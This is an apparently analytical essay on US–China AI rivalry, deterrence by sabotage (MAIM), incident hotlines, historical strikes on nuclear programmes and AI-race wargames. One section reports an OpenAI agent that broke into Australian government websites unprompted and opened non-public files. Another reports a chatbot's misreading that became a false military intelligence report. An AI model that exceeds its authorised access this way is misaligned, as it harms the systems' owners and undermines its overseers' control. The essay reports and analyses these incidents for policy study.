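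American officials may misjudge how much distillation helps Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is overestimating distillation, it will expect the American lead to grow once it blocks the practice. When Chinese models keep improving anyway, Washington may suspect more theft or a hidden national project before considering that Chinese researchers are better than it thought.

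### What each government believes about the other

American suspicions rest partly on a national plan China published in 2017, which set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American politicians often cite it as proof that Beijing wants to dominate the field. Chinese suspicions come in part from what Americans do and say. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Trump has since boasted that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead.

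Each side can therefore quote the other's leaders to support its fears. These quotes are weak evidence of what officials privately believe, because leaders often talk tough to please audiences at home. But they do show that each government can readily explain almost anything the other does as hostile.

The American explanation may be wrong about whether China is racing to superintelligence, which is the point that matters most for MAIM. Beijing's recent plans support Rendall and colleagues' doubts that it is. AI Plus, a policy that China's government issued in 2025, aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it sets no comparable target for building superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, and Zhipu wants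 a model that trains itself. An American analyst who assumed that these companies speak for their government would be more likely to conclude that China is racing to superintelligence than one who read the government's own plans.

Rendall and colleagues fear that the United States could provoke the race it expects. If it speeds up AI development because it thinks China is racing, Chinese leaders have a reason to start racing, and their response will seem to confirm the American belief. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States put more effort into AI safety, both alone and with other countries, and avoid setting off a race.

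A supporter of the deterrence model would reply that China may be racing in secret, in which case American restraint would help it win. The danger is real, but in the earlier example A should turn firm only if it thinks the chance of aggression is above 37.5%, and the public evidence about Chinese policy gives little support for a figure that high. The threshold would be much lower for a government that thought losing the race would be far worse than starting a needless one. Hawks and doves in Washington could therefore still have much of their disagreement even if they agreed on how likely China is to be aggressive.

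### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship by the time officials discovered the error, according to a summary of CNN's reporting (Schuler 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

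The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, who had given intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Commanders were used to trusting documents in that format, so the chatbot's answer looked like ordinary intelligence.

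Officials halted the operation shortly before the boarding, only after they examined the underlying evidence more closely. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence agencies use many different AI systems and have no single standard for checking their output. The discovery therefore seems to have depended more on the caution of a few people than on any rule. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

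One of CNN's four sources said that the episode "almost started a war". A boarding would more likely have caused a serious diplomatic crisis than a war, but nobody could have been sure of that with armed men aboard a foreign ship in wartime.

Chinese leaders would have had little reason to believe that the Americans had made an honest mistake. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none, but Washington declined to apologize. A second false accusation, this time involving troops, would have looked like part of a pattern. Jervis's work suggests that Beijing would have assumed the Americans were acting on a plan, perhaps to test China's resolve or to cut its trade with Iran. Blaming a chatbot afterward would have sounded like a poor excuse.

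The actual Chinese reaction was mild because the boarding never happened. In Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, a Global Times article, the Fudan University scholar Shen Yi called for ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and said the two countries could do this without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. The same newspaper had attacked Anthropic's essay as a Cold War playbook, so its restraint here is mildly encouraging, although restraint is easier when the other side has caught its mistake in time.

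People were in charge at every stage. An analyst asked the question and sent out the answer, and commanders decided to act on it. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the AI system misled the military under direct human supervision, while the public was worrying about AI escaping human control. Trump and Xi's later understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions would not have prevented the error. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern about nuclear weapons. Even if leaders keep the final decision for themselves, AI in sensors and intelligence systems can give them false confidence in the information they use to make it.

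AI could also reduce such errors. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental limits that distort judgement in a crisis. But they also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI system built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. The ship case involved a simpler failure, in that nobody had checked a chatbot's answer against its sources.

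An intelligence agency could make the same mistake about an AI project. For example, a chatbot might misread a set of power contracts and report that an ordinary data centre housed a secret effort to build superintelligence. A boarding party could inspect the ship's cargo, but a government that bombed the data centre might never find out that it had been wrong.

### The break-in in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website without being told to. The model was researching public spending on medicines during an internal OpenAI exercise, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Geo News' *Australian PM says OpenAI hacked govt health website* (2026) reported that the model got into an old health statistics site and opened both public and non-public files. It did not reach individuals' medical records,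 according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) described this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

In August, after an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI discovered what had happened. It told Australian authorities in September by emailing a general address, according to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the matter public, and The New York Times reported it on 23 September. By then, nearly three months had passed since the break-in, which Australia had apparently not noticed.

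OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident". It promised to help work out how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour. Four days later, it disclosed another breach of an Australian government agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

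News that an AI system had broken into a government's servers reached Washington on the second day of Xi's visit. Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the incident raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems taking hostile actions without a political decision. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks, but an intrusion into a government's servers is much more likely to become an international dispute.

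Australia, an American ally, treated the break-in as a company's failure. If the website had belonged to the Chinese government, investigators in Beijing might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI, which has worked for the Pentagon. They would have found that an American system had got past their security and opened files that were not public, and that the company running it had said nothing for three months. The traces would not have shown that the model was looking up spending on medicines, so Beijing would probably have believed the obvious explanation, that the American government was spying.

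In Buchanan's dilemma, the intruder has some purpose, even if the victim cannot tell what it is. In this case no official or engineer had decided to break in, so even perfect intelligence about American intentions would not have explained the intrusion. The case also gives deliberate attackers a new excuse. A state caught breaking into a rival's AI laboratory could blame a model that had acted on its own. Before 2026 few governments would have accepted that story, but now they would have to consider it.

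### When an admission is believable

Whether a victim should believe a claim that an intrusion was accidental depends largely on when it hears the claim. Suppose B finds an American model in its network and thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also that, if B asks after finding the model, the Americans will call it an accident 95% of the time if it was one and 90% of the time if it was an attack. Their saying so then raises B's estimate of an accident only from 50% to about 51%.

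An early report is much stronger evidence of an accident. Suppose that a developer responsible for an accidental intrusion would report it before B noticed in 80% of cases, while a deliberate attacker would do so in only 5%, because reporting would end its access. If a report arrives before B has found anything, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises to 94%. If B finds an intruder that nobody has reported, the chance falls to about 17%. Once early reporting becomes normal, a company that is slow to report an accident can therefore make its own government look responsible for an attack.

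These numbers hold only if the developer knows what its models have done. OpenAI took about two months to find out, so even an immediate report would not have reached Australia before August. A developer that wanted others to believe its reports would have to monitor its models much more closely. It would also have to report before it had finished investigating, which companies dislike because early accounts are often wrong.

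An attacker could report a minor intrusion to hide a major one. B would have to check any report against its own records, and the reporting side would need to give B enough detail to do so. For an intrusion by an AI model, that detail might include the model's instructions and a log of its actions, which could reveal how the company trains its models.

### Hotlines and the September agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The 1971 agreement is the closest precedent for rivals reporting AI accidents to each other, but it covered weapons the two governments controlled themselves,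 whereas private companies run most advanced AI.

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have worked badly. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. China suspended several military channels in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese officials have sometimes treated talking as a favour to withhold from a state that has misbehaved. They may also worry that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. If so, a channel is most likely to fail when both sides are angry and most need it.

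Against that record, the September summit's agreements on a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications are a modest step. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Beijing did not immediately comment after the White House announced the channel. The announcement did not specify what counts as an incident, how quickly a government must report one, or who would answer on the other side.

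The two 2026 cases show why those details matter. Officials would probably not have raised the ship on a channel for AI incidents, because they thought they were dealing with nuclear smuggling until they found the chatbot's error. They would have needed the military channel. Even there, asking about the cargo would have warned a guilty crew, and China would have denied smuggling whether or not it was guilty. China could have made its denial believable by offering to let a third country inspect the ship, as happened with the *Yinhe*. A channel is more useful if each side can use it to offer proof as well as explanations.

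An AI channel is much better suited to a break-in like the Australian one, but the channel connects governments, and the company would know about the break-in first. OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox even when the victim was a friendly country. If the victim had been China, OpenAI would have had to tell the US government, which would then have had to decide whether to admit to China that an American model had broken into Chinese systems. Officials might delay because they feared embarrassment or because a full explanation would reveal something about the model. Legally requiring developers to tell their own government within a day or two, and having a named office on each side that is always staffed, would remove some of these delays.

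Neither channel would do much about the beliefs that make an innocent explanation hard to accept. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" might do more, if officials used it in quiet times to explain what they feared and which actions would alarm them. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said during the visit that the technology must develop under human control. An American hawk might see Xi's caution as an attempt to slow the United States down, and a Chinese hawk might see Trump's confidence as a sign that he intends to win whatever the consequences. Regular meetings would at least let each side test these interpretations before a crisis, by asking about a particular data centre, chip order or intrusion and checking the answer.

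## Evidence from past sabotage and simulated crises

No state is publicly known to have disabled a rival's frontier AI project. The nearest case is Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and nothing suggests it was trying to stop anyone from building advanced AI. The attack shows that data centres can become targets in a war, but it isn't evidence that a government would start a war over one.

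The remaining evidence is indirect. Since the Second World War, states have sometimes attacked each other's nuclear programmes and sometimes decided against it. Researchers have also run simulated AI races, in which people play the leaders of governments and companies.

The main attacks on nuclear programmes outside a wider war all hit countries without nuclear weapons.

| Target | Delay | What the programme did next | Retaliation |
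|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed | Grew in secret | None at the time |
| Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | No known revival | None |
| Iran, Stuxnet | Two years at most | Recovered and expanded | Cyberattacks, some on a third country |
| Iran, since 2025 | Significant, but of uncertain length | Shut out inspectors | Months of open hostilities |

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet software damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. A Belarusian security company discovered the software in June 2010, after it had spread to tens of thousands of computers unrelated to uranium enrichment.

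Officials in the Obama administration estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, according to the journalist David Sanger. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) disputes this, arguing that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew over the same period and that discovering the attack taught Iran to protect its plants better. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) explains why the damage was modest. Wrecking many machines at once would have alerted Iran to the attack, so the attackers settled for failures that looked ordinary.

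A saboteur of an AI project would face the same choice, since damage small enough to pass for a fault would probably cause only a short delay. But a short delay could matter more in an AI race, because an AI developer wants to stay ahead, while Iran only had to get a bomb eventually. A delay of 18 months would more than erase the American lead over China, by Amodei's estimate of that lead.

Repeating the success would be harder. Suppose the first attack delays a project by a year, and each later one delays it half as long as the one before because the target has learned from experience. No number of attacks could then delay the project by more than two years in total.

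Iran did eventually retaliate. From late 2011, hackers linked to Iran overloaded the websites of American banks, and in 2012 an attack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. A leaked 2013 document from the US National Security Agency described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. The exchange stayed well short of war, which lends some support to starting with covert sabotage, as MAIM's escalation ladder does. But some of the worst damage was to Aramco, a company in a third country.

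### Osirak

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a 1981 raid, but the attack may have made Iraq more determined to get a nuclear bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes the Iraqi programme before the raid as disorganized and drifting. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret effort to enrich uranium. By one common account, its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000 over the next decade. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991. Inspectors who entered Iraq after its defeat in the Gulf War that year found a much larger programme than outsiders had suspected.

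Defenders of Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor can point out that it closed off the plutonium route to a bomb and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Nobody can say how fast Iraq would have progressed toward a bomb without the raid. Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and did not retaliate.

After the raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. This is probably the closest historical parallel to MAIM, because a state that had just destroyed one project made a standing public threat to destroy others like it. The threat did not stop Iraq's secret programme. Syria later built a secret reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007. The threat may have frightened other governments out of starting, which would have left little trace in the record. But in the known cases it mostly changed how states pursued the bomb.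 If AI developers reacted the same way, by moving work to smaller and better-hidden sites, their rivals would find it harder to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

### The attack on China that never came

In the early 1960s the United States had to decide whether to stop China, a hostile rival, from acquiring nuclear weapons, a choice much like the one MAIM describes. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In 1963 the Kennedy administration studied options from sabotage to air strikes. It also sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together against China, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

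A State Department study the next year concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, though they were willing to reconsider if fighting with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

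American intelligence about China's nuclear programme was poor. In August the intelligence agencies had thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium. Officials could not be confident that an attack would hit every site that mattered.

China had no nuclear weapons to strike back with, so the United States had less to fear than either superpower would now, yet it still held back. Its main reason was that the new weapon would not let its owner dominate, which resembles Fearon's view of AGI. If superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, as some expect, the stakes would be far higher this time. The precedent is therefore good evidence that governments tolerate large shifts in power, but weaker evidence of what they would do if they expected to lose everything. The advisers made an exception for a wider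 conflict, which fits Delaney's suggestion that a war over Taiwan would make attacks on AI infrastructure more likely.

### Iran since 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign in June 2025. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A leaked early American assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, but the Pentagon soon put it at one to two years.

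The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, lists preventing Iran from ever having a nuclear weapon among Trump's aims. Officials and experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) said that by August the strikes had significantly slowed the programme but not eliminated it. Ynet's Hebrew report *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026) quotes a warning that Iran could build a bomb in less than a year.

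The bombing damaged the plants much more than the enriched uranium they had already produced. In February the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated that Isfahan held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, just below weapons grade. If enriched further, that would be enough for nine or ten bombs. According to Ynet, most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach it through a narrow opening.

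A trained AI model is even easier to save, because its owner can copy it to another site before an attack. Bombing a data centre would destroy the computers needed to train a successor and to run the model on a large scale, but the best existing model would probably survive.

The strikes also left outsiders knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of June, Iran had not told the IAEA what had happened to the nuclear material there. In November the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, Reuters reported. Western officials now think Iran is more likely to pursue a bomb in secret than it was before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*.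 Attention has moved to another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike and which is the subject of a new report described in Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

Force did not make Iran more willing to bargain either. A preliminary peace deal was in place by mid-June, but American strikes were continuing in July. US intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September Iran's leaders believed they better understood their own military strengths and the limits of American pressure, according to the assessments in Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026).

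Iran's retaliation in the 2026 war has been far more damaging than its response to Stuxnet. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that in late August Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the war was draining American military stocks and political support. The United States or China could punish an attacker much more severely than Iran has.

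### When states attack

The famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember attacks and forget the times a government considered attacking but did not. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to correct for this in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) by collecting cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons.

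In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme if the two had fought before, their foreign policy interests diverged, or the other country was highly autocratic. Their follow-up, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), found that some attacks had delayed the target's programme, usually modestly.

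If the same pattern held for AI, the United States would be more likely to consider attacking a Chinese project than the reverse, because only China is highly autocratic. Writers on MAIM usually assume the opposite, that China would sabotage a leading American project. But by 1964 the United States had fought China in Korea, disagreed with it about almost everything and regarded it as a dictatorship, and it still chose not to attack. The three conditions seem better at predicting when governments will discuss an attack than whether they will carry it out.

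The data also leave out the targets most relevant to AI, those that already had nuclear weapons. Attackers choose when to strike, so the attacks that happened were probably more likely to succeed than the ones governments rejected. But states tend to attack the programmes that frighten them most, and the governments behind those may be the hardest to discourage. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

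### Intelligence Rising

Simulations can put two nuclear-armed rivals into an AI race. The longest-running example is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that grew out of exercises at Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two of the four teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours. Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its research effort. The teams commit to their choices without knowing the others' choices, and can keep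 some of their own secret. A facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The teams are heading towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A final roll usually decides whether the system is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, without giving an exact number, that in "quite a few games" the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching its goal. The typical attack was a cyber operation by a government and its allied company, which might halt the leader's project or position the attackers to steal its results. Some games ended in military conflict, and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. Theft of models or research secrets was more common than any of these. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, mainly to gain computing power.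 Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

In the games, the teams that attacked mostly feared what would happen after the leader finished its system. Without a treaty to protect their independence, they saw the system as a threat to their state's survival or expected it to impose the leader's values permanently. Some attacked because they thought the leader was neglecting safety, and China did this most often when two American companies were racing each other. The case for MAIM rests on these two fears.

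Fear of attack did not stop teams in the games from pursuing transformative AI alone, even though Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such teams could reasonably expect a cyberattack. Abecassis saw the same thing in other crisis simulations. The games predated the MAIM proposal, so they did not test whether agreed red lines and explicit warnings would have worked better.

Players seemed to think cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force, which fits the earlier point that states can threaten cyberattacks more credibly. Building up cyber forces was also more destabilizing than building up armies, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

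### How far to trust the games

The same three people helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the games and wrote the analysis. They warn that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They also relied heavily on memory, because they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

Some of the rules encourage conflict. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, which left players little time to build trust. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop AI together, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it wanted to comply or cheat, and usually at least one team cheated. A real government would also be tempted to cheat, but it would not have a facilitator prompting it to consider the option.

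The players were unusual too. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and half of the games took place in Britain. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Attacks by teams playing China therefore reflected what Westerners interested in AI risk thought China would do.

Above all, the players had nothing to lose. War on the Rocks, a publication on military strategy, notes that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. Ordering an attack makes a game more interesting, and the retaliation hurts no one. Johnson's advisers had months to think, and would have had to live with the consequences of attacking China. Where the games and the 1964 decision suggest different conclusions, the real decision deserves more weight, although it concerned a smaller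 threat.

The games are more useful for showing how people reason. War on the Rocks argues that a wargame is valuable partly for showing how and why players reach their decisions, especially if they play it only once or twice. The recurring fear of living under a rival's AI is evidence of that reasoning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see an agreement that protects both democratic and undemocratic governments as critical to a good outcome. Patell and Guest's work on restraint suggests that it would be hard to make such a promise believable.

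### Other games

RAND runs shorter exercises called Day After AGI. Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes 52 two-hour sessions that used nine crisis scenarios and took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players a session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts its total number of simulations in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which players discuss a crisis for the United States in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. In the scenario it covers, players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The same crisis can lead to different advice depending on what officials already believe about AI. But the format mainly tests advice to one government, so it provides little evidence about how a rival would react.

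Ordinary AI may not have the same effect. In crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran in 2023, the organizers randomly varied how advanced the rival's AI was. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this made no observable difference to the players' strategies. That result is compatible with Intelligence Rising, where players attacked over a technology that the rules made decisive. If leaders come to see AI as one military tool among many, they may not think it worth fighting a war over.

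War on the Rocks reports that in another wargame, Tantalus, threats of punishment deterred players from cyber operations as often as from conventional attacks. But players made such threats far less often when they expected a cyber operation. If governments behave the same way, some sabotage of AI projects may happen because nobody threatened to punish the saboteur, even though a threat would have worked.
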